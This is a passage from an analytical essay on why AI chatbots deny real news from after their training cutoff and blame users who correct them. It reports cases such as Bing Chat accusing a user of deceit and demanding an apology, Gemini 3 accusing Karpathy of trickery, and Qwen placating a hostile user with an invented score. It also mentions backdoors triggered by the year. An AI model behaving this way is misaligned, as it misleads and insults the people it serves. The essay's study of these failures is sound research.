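A model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities a model assigns to its words follow the evidence and whether the answer is correct, while its stated confidence is closer to a measure of how ready it is to commit to an answer. ChatGPT's talk of overwhelming evidence may therefore have reflected its commitment to the denial more than any weighing of the articles.

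### Tests with events after the cutoff

Kumaran and colleagues asked about latitudes, general knowledge and school mathematics, so no question depended on an event after the training cutoff. Some other experiments used such events but measured different things.

Pęzik and colleagues asked models about real news without giving them any articles or arguing with them. The share of questions about news after their cutoffs that models declined to answer ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute this range to differences in post-training.

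*RealFactBench* (2025) tested models' fact-checking on claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025, and the models did much worse on the newer ones. This confirms that models judge recent claims badly but does not show whether evidence would have helped.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tests more directly how a model judges claims about events it doesn't know. The researchers asked a model about 20 real events and kept the eight of which it had no reliable knowledge. They then wrote 240 false claims and 40 true ones about those events. The model reported that it had no reliable basis for judging 108 of the false claims, but that general knowledge was enough to refute 122. This supports the case for skepticism, since it suggests that a model can often reject a false claim about an unfamiliar event. However, most of the claims were false, so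 a model that rejected everything would be right on about 86% of them but wrong on every true one.

None of these experiments recreated the Maduro dispute, in which a user presented genuine reports of a post-cutoff event and kept insisting they were true. Such an experiment would also need forged reports of similar quality, because otherwise a model that believed everything would get a perfect score.

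### From doubt to accusation

The careful-reasoning account is strongest in explaining why good evidence can make a model more suspicious of the user. If a model assigns zero probability to the year being 2025, no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes's rule, so the model has to explain a convincing article from 2025 in some other way. It may conclude that the user is confused or is deceiving it.

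Suppose the model starts with a 95% probability that the user is confused and a 5% probability that the user is lying, and assumes a liar is 100 times more likely than a confused user to present a polished article. Seeing one raises the odds of deception from 5 to 95 to 500 to 95, a probability of about 84%. A better article would raise them further. This matches Karpathy's experience with Gemini 3, which accused him of trickery again each time he showed it new evidence.

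The arithmetic depends on the model being certain that the year isn't 2025, and no careful reasoner would be certain of that. If the model allowed even a 1% chance that it was 2025, a genuine-looking article would make that more likely, and the model would have to weigh that explanation against forgery. The first illustration shows that 1% would be far too low.

A model can also be suspicious without being hostile. When Kaufman asked Gemini 3 about the vice president, it suspected a test but still tried to answer him. Bing once blamed a user even though it had the year right, so it was not reasoning from an outdated premise. A wrong year can lead a model to infer that someone is lying to it, but that inference does not require it to accuse the person or demand an apology.

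## The view that the hostility comes from the persona and the conversation

The fourth explanation is that a wrong belief leads to an accusation only when something else pushes the reply that way, which could be the character the model got from its training and instructions, or the conversation so far. Without that push, a suspicious model can still do the task, as Gemini 3 did with Blair's newsletter.

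Pringle quotes one of Bing's replies in the Avatar dispute: "Maybe you are joking, maybe you are serious. Either way, I don't appreciate it." This suggests that Bing's complaint did not rest on any conclusion about the user's motives, whereas a careful reasoner would treat a joke and an honest mistake differently.

Bing was also hostile when the date was not in dispute. gHacks' *Bing is broken* describes an argument between Bing and Harry McCracken, the global technology editor of *Fast Company*, about the history of his high school. Bing refused to admit an error and told him, "You are only making yourself look foolish and stubborn."

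Models usually contradict people much more gently than Bing did. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested models in several languages on questions that contain a false statement. Some models push back, but often indirectly and with mixed signals, and they become less clear when the prompt sounds more authoritative. In tests with crowdworkers, the replies failed to correct or prevent misconceptions. If models are usually too vague when they disagree, disagreement alone is a poor explanation for Bing's hostility.

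### How earlier replies shape the next one

A language model writes each reply by predicting text that fits everything before it. For the third reply in a chat, the relevant probability is

p(reply 3 | system prompt, message 1, reply 1, message 2, reply 2, message 3)

The model's own replies are part of the text it continues, and nothing in that text marks them as true or false. An early false claim therefore makes later claims that agree with it more likely. Tone can work the same way, because one angry line often follows another in the stories and forum threads that models learn from.

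Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a 2% chance of a sharp reply if all its earlier replies were polite, and a 60% chance straight after a sharp one. A chat of five replies then has about a 10% chance of containing a sharp one, and a chat of 15 replies about 26%. After the first sharp reply, the chance that the next two are also sharp is 36%, compared with 0.04% if each reply had a 2% chance regardless of the last. Quarrels would be rare but would tend to continue once they began.

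### False claims that support earlier ones

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested how early false claims affect ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem. On average, ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

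The models then made false claims to support their wrong answers. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677, although the product is 9,685. Asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. In new conversations, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because the first mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made wrong answers much rarer, but most of the remaining ones still included snowballed claims.

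Bing's switch to 2022 looks like a snowballed claim. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) notes that Bing gave the right date when asked directly. It gave the wrong date only when supporting its statement that the film was not out.

A preference for consistency doesn't fully explain why Bing kept its false claim about the film, since it had also stated the correct year. But the claim about the film came first and answered the user's question, while the date was a supporting detail. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested also kept their answers and made up details to fit. Bing later defended the new date in the same way, with claims about the user's phone and its own sources.

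### Errors in the model's own replies

A model may miss a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because the mistake is in its own reply. Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the end of the model's reply, which the model then had to continue.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

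A hypothetical model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's, but 28% of the time when the error was in its own reply, would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its success rate. The measured blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

This difference could help direct blame at the user. A model that readily finds mistakes in the user's messages but overlooks those in its own will tend to look for the fault in the user. Gemini 2.5 did this when it listed four possible reasons for the disagreement about the year and left out its own error.

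Tsui interrupted the habit by adding just the word "Wait" after the model's error, which shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. At least half of the examples in several common collections contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example in two collections written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Newer chatbots trained on examples from reasoning models may therefore correct their mistakes more easily. In the dispute over 2027, ChatGPT and Claude each opened with a wrong "No" and then corrected it without hostility.

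Tsui planted most of these errors. The effect was much smaller for mistakes that models had made on their own. When Tsui moved those mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model with no knowledge of the current year would not notice the mistake in its own message or the user's.

In their latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found a similar tendency to stick to earlier answers. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points.

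Models also differ greatly in how they respond to a challenge. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 math problems, roughly half of them unsolvable. They then questioned every answer in three ways, by asking "Are you sure?", by asking the same question with the answer included, and by suggesting that the answer should be 36.

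GPT-4o kept 72% to 77% of its wrong answers, and Microsoft's Phi-4 kept 75% to 92%. A DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems but also abandoned 31% to 43% of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its right answers to solvable problems and 57% to 59% of its wrong ones. All five models faced the same challenges, so the differences must come from the models. These figures measure stubbornness, though, and the researchers did not report whether any model blamed the user.

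### What repeated rejection does to a model's tone

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles and factual questions such as the capital of France, and rejected every answer. Another model rated the distress expressed in each reply from 0 to 10.

In eight-turn conversations, the average score for Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of these conversations reached a score the researchers counted as high, compared with fewer than 1% for models other than Gemma and Gemini. Gemma's tone got worse over the conversation, as the persona explanation predicts, but the tone of most models stayed calm under the same pressure.

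To find out where the difference came from, the researchers had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of replies. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The researchers then trained Gemma to prefer calm answers, using only 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The share of highly distressed replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science and common misconceptions did not drop. A developer can therefore change a model's manner with almost no effect on its knowledge.

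The preceding text also affected the models' tone. When the researchers had models continue a reply that was already extremely negative, none of them, including the retrained Gemma, reliably shifted to a calmer tone. This supports the idea that a quarrel can sustain itself, but the test covered only the continuation of a single reply, whereas in a real dispute the user speaks before the model's next turn.

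But the replies from Gemma and Gemini mostly expressed self-blame. In a separate test for several negative emotions, Gemma scored highest among the open models on every one except anger. The closest match to Bing's behavior came from a Gemini Flash model, which replied, "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages". It refused to continue, as Bing had threatened to do, but didn't demand an apology. Repeated contradiction can evidently destabilize a model's tone in different ways, and these experiments don't show what makes it hostile to the user.

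A hostile user does not necessarily get a hostile reply either. In an example from *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), Qwen3-8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. A simulated user insisted that Alexander Zverev had won, accused the model of lying and demanded an apology. Qwen apologized, agreed that Zverev was the champion, and made up a score for the final. The user had treated Qwen much as Bing treated the Avatar user. The invented score is also a snowballed claim, this time in support of the user's error.

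### Measurements of the persona inside a model

Other researchers look for the persona in a model's internal activity. In earlier work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues found that particular directions in this activity can control character traits, and that post-training can shift a model along them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to three open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta in *The Assistant Axis*.

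Researchers instructed three models to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded each model's internal activity as it answered questions. Then they subtracted the average for these characters from the model's activity in its normal role. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual assistant persona. "Petty" was among the five traits least like the normal assistant in two of the three models, while "calm" was among the closest in one and "patient" and "diplomatic" in another. A reply like Bing's would probably lie well away from the assistant end of the axis.

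Lu and colleagues then followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their usual persona in coding and writing tasks but drifted from it when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. None of these conversations was a dispute about facts. The factual questions in the experiments by Soligo and colleagues come closer, but the user offered no evidence, and the model was right when, for example, it named Paris as the capital of France. Neither study tested a model that was wrong about the date when the user had proof.

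One result from Lu and colleagues weakens the idea that a model's hostility builds from one reply to the next. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends most on the latest message and less on its previous position, although that message is itself a response to the conversation. If this also held for Bing, a conciliatory message should have calmed it. But in the exchange that gHacks quotes, Bing told the Avatar user, "You have lost my trust and respect," after the user claimed good intentions.

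Some questions in that dispute resembled the ones that caused drift. For example, the user asked Bing why it sounded aggressive, which invited it to talk about itself instead of the film. But Bing had already told the user that they were wasting its time, so the question cannot have started the hostility.

A developer could also create a hostile persona by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training examples that cause unexpected behavior. They collected 6,575 sets of examples across eight behaviors, including distress or hostility toward a critical user. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of these sets picked out a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Inspecting a hostile chatbot's training data might therefore not reveal the cause.

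Ye and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which training a model on outdated bird names led it to respond as if it lived in the 19th century. A persona can evidently include a date, so in principle the same persona could produce both the wrong year and the hostile tone. The recorded disputes show no sign of this, since the chatbots named years close to the end of their training or, in Bing's case, a year that suited its argument.

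### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on chats

Microsoft published its own explanation in February 2023, a few days after the Avatar exchange. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into an unintended tone, in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". The company's two reasons were that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. A spokesperson repeated the point about long chats to Silicon Republic for an article that included the Avatar dispute.

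The Avatar exchange fits this explanation poorly. The parts that Willison and Business Today published include about 13 messages from the user. The full conversation was somewhat longer and may have reached 15, but the tone changed well before that. Bing first suggested that the user was "confused or mistaken" after about the sixth message and complained of wasted time after about the ninth.

The user's tone doesn't explain much either. Microsoft wrote that the problem took "a lot of prompting", but this user had asked for film times, corrected the year and said their intentions were good. Tone better explains Hutchins's exchange, because he had accused Bing of gaslighting him before it called him "confused or delusional". Both users, whatever their tone, had contradicted the chatbot.

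Microsoft listed wrong answers and bad tone as separate problems with separate remedies. To improve factual answers, it planned to give the model four times as much source material. For long chats, it considered a tool for clearing the conversation and starting again.

By February 18, according to The Decoder, Microsoft had limited chat sessions to five messages and users to 50 messages a day. Microsoft said most users ended their sessions in fewer than five messages. In a later update, it described a limit of six turns, with a counter below each reply, and said it had improved behaviors that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial".

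A five-message limit would have ended the Avatar exchange at about the point where Bing changed the year to 2022, just before it began criticizing the user. It would not have prevented the original error, which came in Bing's second reply. Microsoft's adoption of the limit shows that it believed conversation length mattered, but it released no figures on how often Bing became hostile before and after the change.

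### How the chatbots' manners differed

All the chatbots below were wrong about the date or the news, but they portrayed the user in very different ways.

| Chatbot and subject | How it explained the disagreement | What it asked of the user | How its position ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat on *Avatar* | The user was confused, rude and deceitful | An apology, silence on the subject, or a new chat | Unchanged |
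| Gemini 2.5 on the script | A typing error or a wrong clock | To carry on with the script | Unchanged |
| Gemini 3 and Karpathy | Karpathy was tricking it with AI-generated fakes | Nothing on record | It apologized after a search |
| Perplexity on Maduro | Misinformation or hypothetical scenarios had misled the user | Nothing | Nobody challenged it |
| ChatGPT on Maduro, April 2026 | Fabrications had fooled the user, who had not been careless | A link to a real article, or its text | It conceded later that day |
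| ChatGPT on Mamdani | The user was confused | To check his sources | It conceded, then relapsed |

ChatGPT faced far more evidence in the Maduro dispute than Bing did in the Avatar exchange, yet it stayed milder, so the amount of pressure does not explain the differences. On the careful-reasoning account, that evidence should have made ChatGPT the most suspicious of the user. Instead, it suspected the documents and treated the author as a victim of them.

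Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 are a closer comparison, because both came from Google and had the same wrong year. But Karpathy pressed much harder than the user with the script, so his evidence may have contributed to Gemini 3's harsher replies, along with any change in the model's character.

### Whether the belief drives the manner

Karpathy's case appears to count against the persona explanation. Gemini 3 stopped accusing him as soon as a search gave it the right year, even though its earlier accusations were still in the conversation. If its persona or the preceding argument had caused the hostility, one might expect some of it to remain after the correction.

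This is a serious problem for the idea of momentum. The conversation already contained a long run of accusations when Karpathy turned on search, but the next reply was not another accusation. A single strong piece of new information outweighed them. That agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest input matters most, and it suggests that a quarrel continues mainly as long as the disagreement does.

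Hostility that ends once the chatbot and the user agree does little to undermine the persona view, because a chatbot that tends to accuse people who contradict it then has no reason to do so. A better test is to compare two chatbots that both have the right year. Gemini 3 apologized to Karpathy, but Bing still blamed the user in an anonymous report of the second Avatar conversation. If that report is accurate, a false belief about the year cannot explain the difference.

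The content of Gemini 3's accusations depended on its belief about the year, but Bing's charges of rudeness and demand for an apology did not. Gemini 2.5 stayed polite while insisting on the wrong year, which shows that a chatbot can persist in this mistake without becoming hostile.

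## What instructions and training have changed, and which explanation that favors

If a mistaken chatbot can stay polite, a developer can try to correct the mistake, its manner, or both. Anthropic's system prompts for Claude contain instructions on each, and the company publishes dated versions that show how the wording has changed.

### Anthropic's instructions on recent news

In its July 2024 prompt for Claude Opus 3, Anthropic gave the model the current date and told it to answer as a highly informed person from August 2023 would if talking to someone from the current date. The prompt had no rule about claims of later events. Anthropic had added one by October and has reworded it since.

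| Date of prompt | Model | End of its knowledge | Rule on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 12, 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | None |
| October 22, 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | April 2024 | "never claims or implies they are unverified or rumors" |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | "avoids agreeing with or denying claims" |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | "neither confirms nor denies" claims it can't verify without search |

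The October 2024 rule distinguished "I can't check this," which describes Claude's own limits, from "this is unverified," which casts doubt on the news. Perplexity cast that kind of doubt when it attributed the reports about Maduro to misinformation. The October 2024 prompt also allowed Claude to discuss an event as the user presented it, without confirming or denying that it had happened.

The 2026 versions forbid agreement as well as denial, so they guard against both sycophancy and stubbornness. They also instruct Claude to answer questions about officeholders with the latest name it knows, mention that the answer may be outdated and point the user to web search. A model with no data from 2026, for example, would name Eric Adams as mayor of New York and add that he might have left office.

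Anthropic has also included particular facts in its prompts. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president, but the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released twelve days later, did not. Sonnet's reliable knowledge extended about two months later than Opus's, so Anthropic may have decided that the statement was unnecessary.

The prompt for Claude Opus 5 covers an event just after the model's cutoff. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm this "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny it. Willison reads the notice as a safeguard against wrong answers about the export controls. Under the general rule alone, Claude could only have replied that it didn't know, an awkward answer about its developer's products. But a notice like this only prevents errors about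 the event it covers.

Anthropic also asks Claude to be warm with users, "without making negative assumptions about their judgment or abilities", and not to mistake a reasonable disagreement for a sign that a user has lost touch with reality. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that Claude should avoid "speculating on the motivations of anyone other than itself" unless someone asks. This line is in a passage about mental health, so Anthropic probably didn't write it with arguments about the year in mind. Still, a model that followed it would not accuse a user of playing a trick.

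These prompts show only some of the instructions that Claude receives. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions used when search is on. When Willison asked about an instruction missing from the published prompt, Claude described further blocks of text, including guidelines on web search. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of two Claude prompts from spring 2026, lists a new section called "search_first" at the top of the instructions. Anthropic's published version for the same model begins with product information.

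### Google's and OpenAI's guidance

Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* gives developers very different advice. It warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the text in a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by claiming that crabs are fictional and have never existed. To prevent this, the guide recommends telling the model that the supplied text is its only source of information for the session. The sample prompt tells the model not to use "your own knowledge or common sense".

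Google describes this as a problem with hypothetical scenarios. But a genuine article from 2026 can contradict what a model learned in training that ended in 2024, just as a story about fictional crabs can. Google's remedy would probably have made Gemini 3 accept Karpathy's articles. It would also make the model accept forgeries, so it suits a company's own trusted documents better than an open conversation.

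The guide also cautions against broad commands such as "do not infer", because the model may then fail at basic logic or arithmetic. Google suggests instead telling it to base its deductions on the supplied text. This matters for dates because a model has to infer from its cutoff and the current date that it has missed some news.

*gemini 3 pro*, an unofficial copy of that model's instructions, requires the model to use the current date when it writes search queries, and adds "Remember it is 2025." Google has recommended nearly the same line to developers who use Gemini 3 Flash. Unlike a date that software fills in, a fixed year goes out of date, so a developer who pasted in this line in December 2025 and forgot about it would have been giving the model the wrong year by January. Karpathy suspected a stale prompt like this in his own dispute.

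OpenAI's sample message for its gpt-oss models includes both a cutoff and a current date. A model that suspends judgment about recent events needs the cutoff to identify which events are too recent for it. In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024. Someone replied that the model had either made this up or, more likely, read it in a system prompt, and advised developers to build software that doesn't depend on knowing the cutoff. A model that dates its cutoff too early will suspend judgment about events covered in its training data, which is unhelpful but less harmful than a false denial.

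### Suspended judgment on the Maduro question

*Wired*'s question about Maduro shows how the stance works in practice. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2024, its prompt gives the date as January 3, 2026, and it has no search tool. It could reply:

> I can't tell whether this happened. My training data ends in September 2024, more than a year ago, and I can't search the news here. Maduro was president then, and the United States disputed his claim to have won the July 2024 election. A news site will have the latest. If you paste in a report, I can help you make sense of it.

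The reply leaves both possibilities open and explains why the model can't choose between them. It offers background with a date attached, so the user can see that it is old. It does not mention hoaxes or misinformation, because the model has no evidence of either. If the model has a search tool, it should search first and then answer the question.

A rule against confirming or denying anything can be too strict. If the user pastes in several consistent reports, the model has good reason to think the capture probable and should be free to say so. It should also be free to reject some claims outright, such as a report that a long-dead president signed a treaty yesterday.

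A model can also state the rule and then break it, as ChatGPT did in the April 2026 dispute over Maduro.

### Training, and the newest models

Developers can also train a model to use the date it is given. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with a date line in its system prompt, its average error in naming the stated year fell from 6.82 years to 0.45. The larger OLMo2-7B named the stated year every time without this training, so bigger models may not need it to name the year. But OLMo2-7B matched its tenses to that year for only 15.7% of targets.

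Training can address tone as well. Soligo and colleagues calmed Gemma using 280 pairs of replies that had nothing to do with dates, so a developer could try the same method on a chatbot that accuses people.

A third approach is to train the model to expect that its knowledge will be months old and that search results will surprise it. This would address Gemini's mistake of treating surprising news as a sign of fiction. Someone who had read Gemini's doubts about real news suggested the approach in an online discussion, but no test supports it.

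Models released since mid-2026 still give outdated answers. GPT-6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both gave many in Phan and Nguyen's study of Vietnam's provinces. But the researchers did not argue with the models, so their results don't show whether the newest chatbots still blame users who correct them.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

The four explanations lead to different expectations on four points.

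| | Missing date or search | Old year in the weights | Careful reasoning | Persona and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a stated date end the dispute? | Yes | Only partly; the model may name the right year and still treat recent events as future | Yes, if the operator supplies it | It may correct the error but leave the blame |
| Do search results end it? | Yes | Usually, with some relapses | Yes, if the model ran the search itself | They may correct the error but leave the blame |
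| Does hostility vary while the error stays the same? | No prediction | No prediction | Yes, with the strength of the user's evidence | Yes, with instructions, post-training and tone |
| Does training against false claims increase denial of true news? | Not if a search runs | No prediction | Yes, if it makes forgery seem more likely | Yes, if it rewards standing firm |

Stating the correct date doesn't always prevent these disputes, which favors the explanation that the old year is in the model's weights. Gemini 3 had the correct date in its prompt when it treated Blair's newsletter as fiction, and Bing named the right day before it argued for the wrong year. In another conversation, Gemini 3 Pro took the date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. This counts against the explanation that the models are reasoning carefully, because a date from the operator is among the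 best evidence a model without search can have. The unofficial Gemini 3 prompt also supports the weights explanation, since Google would have little reason to insist that the model use the date in its searches if supplying it were enough. A stated date does sometimes work, as when Gemini 2.5 used one to calculate how many days of an experiment remained.

Karpathy's dispute is the clearest case of search results changing a chatbot's response. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model accused him of gaslighting and trickery, then expressed astonishment and apologized once it had live information. Every explanation allows for a search to correct the error, so this outcome alone does little to show which one is right.

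Gemini 3 rejected search results that Karpathy showed it but accepted those from its own search tool. That difference fits careful reasoning rather than an old year in the weights, because the news was equally surprising from either source. But Gemini 3 Pro has also dismissed results from its own searches as simulated, which careful reasoning can't easily explain.

Turning on search may change a model's instructions as well as the information it has. Anthropic, for example, uses different system prompts for Claude chats with search on. If Google did the same in Karpathy's case, part of the improvement could have come from the new prompt.

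Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 made the same error, but Gemini 2.5 was polite and Gemini 3 made accusations. This favors the persona explanation, although Karpathy pressed Gemini 3 harder than the user with the script pressed Gemini 2.5. Soligo and colleagues' retraining of Gemma is better evidence that a model's manner can change without a change in its knowledge, but they measured distress rather than accusations.

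Anthropic's separate instructions on tone and on recent news fit the persona explanation but support it only weakly, since a company has many reasons to want a polite chatbot. A direct test would be to give Claude the same wrong date with and without the tone instructions. Outside researchers could do this through the API, where they write the system prompt themselves.

**Training against false claims.** This point has the least evidence. One conjecture is that training against prompt injection made Gemini suspicious of real news. Developers have reason to teach some suspicion. Anthropic warns Claude to be cautious with tagged text in a user's message, even if it is labeled as coming from Anthropic, because users can write such text themselves. A user could fake a date line the same way, and van Adrichem and colleagues cite research in which attackers trigger hidden behavior by manipulating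 the year. A model that applied the warning too broadly might reject a true date from an honest user.

Better training could also reduce both kinds of error by teaching a model to distinguish claims it can refute from claims it has never heard. Models differ widely in how often they decline questions about unfamiliar news. Pęzik and colleagues attributed these differences to post-training, but they didn't isolate the effect of training against false claims.

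### An experiment to separate them

One experiment could test most of these predictions together. Researchers would choose a model and collect 40 true events from after its training cutoff. They would create 40 matching false claims, each by changing an important detail of a real event, and write equally polished articles for both sets. The false claims would keep a model that believes everything from looking ideal.

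They would then vary four things:

| What varies | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Date line | None | The correct date |
| Search | Off | On, using a fixed collection of recent news pages |
| Persona | Courteous and ready to admit mistakes | Assertive and inclined to defend its answers |
| User's tone | Polite | Irritated |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. In each one, a simulated user would ask about the event, insist that it happened, paste in an article, then add a second article and ask the model to reconsider. Only the tone of these messages would vary. With five repetitions of each claim, the experiment would need 80 × 16 × 5 = 6,400 conversations.

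Graders would rate every reply on the five-step scale without knowing the condition or whether the claim was true. A reply that suspended judgment would score zero. The researchers would analyze the false claims separately, because denying those is correct and accepting them could be sycophancy. An accusation in response to a false claim would still count as an accusation, since a person can repeat a false report in good faith.

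The most useful comparison would be between how often the model denied true news and how often it accused the user. These results are invented:

| Condition | Denied true news | Accused the user | Accusations per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive persona, no search | 40% | 10% | 25 |
| Assertive persona, search on | 4% | 1% | 25 |
| Courteous persona, no search | 40% | 2% | 5 |

In this example, search nearly eliminates the accusations, but only by eliminating the denials. When the model is still wrong, it is as likely to blame the user as before. The courteous persona makes the model much less accusatory but doesn't correct the error. Together, these results would support the explanation that the model is wrong because it lacks search and hostile because of its original persona.

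Other results would favor the remaining explanations. If the model named the correct year from the date line but still denied the news as often as before, the old year in the weights would be a likely cause. If the model made accusations more often after the second article, even with a polite user and a courteous persona, it would be treating stronger evidence as a more convincing forgery, as the careful-reasoning account predicts.

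The experiment varies the persona only through instructions, but post-training may have a larger effect. It also does not test the effect of training against false claims. Researchers could test both by retraining one copy of an open model to stay calm when contradicted and another to reject false claims, then running the same conversations with each.
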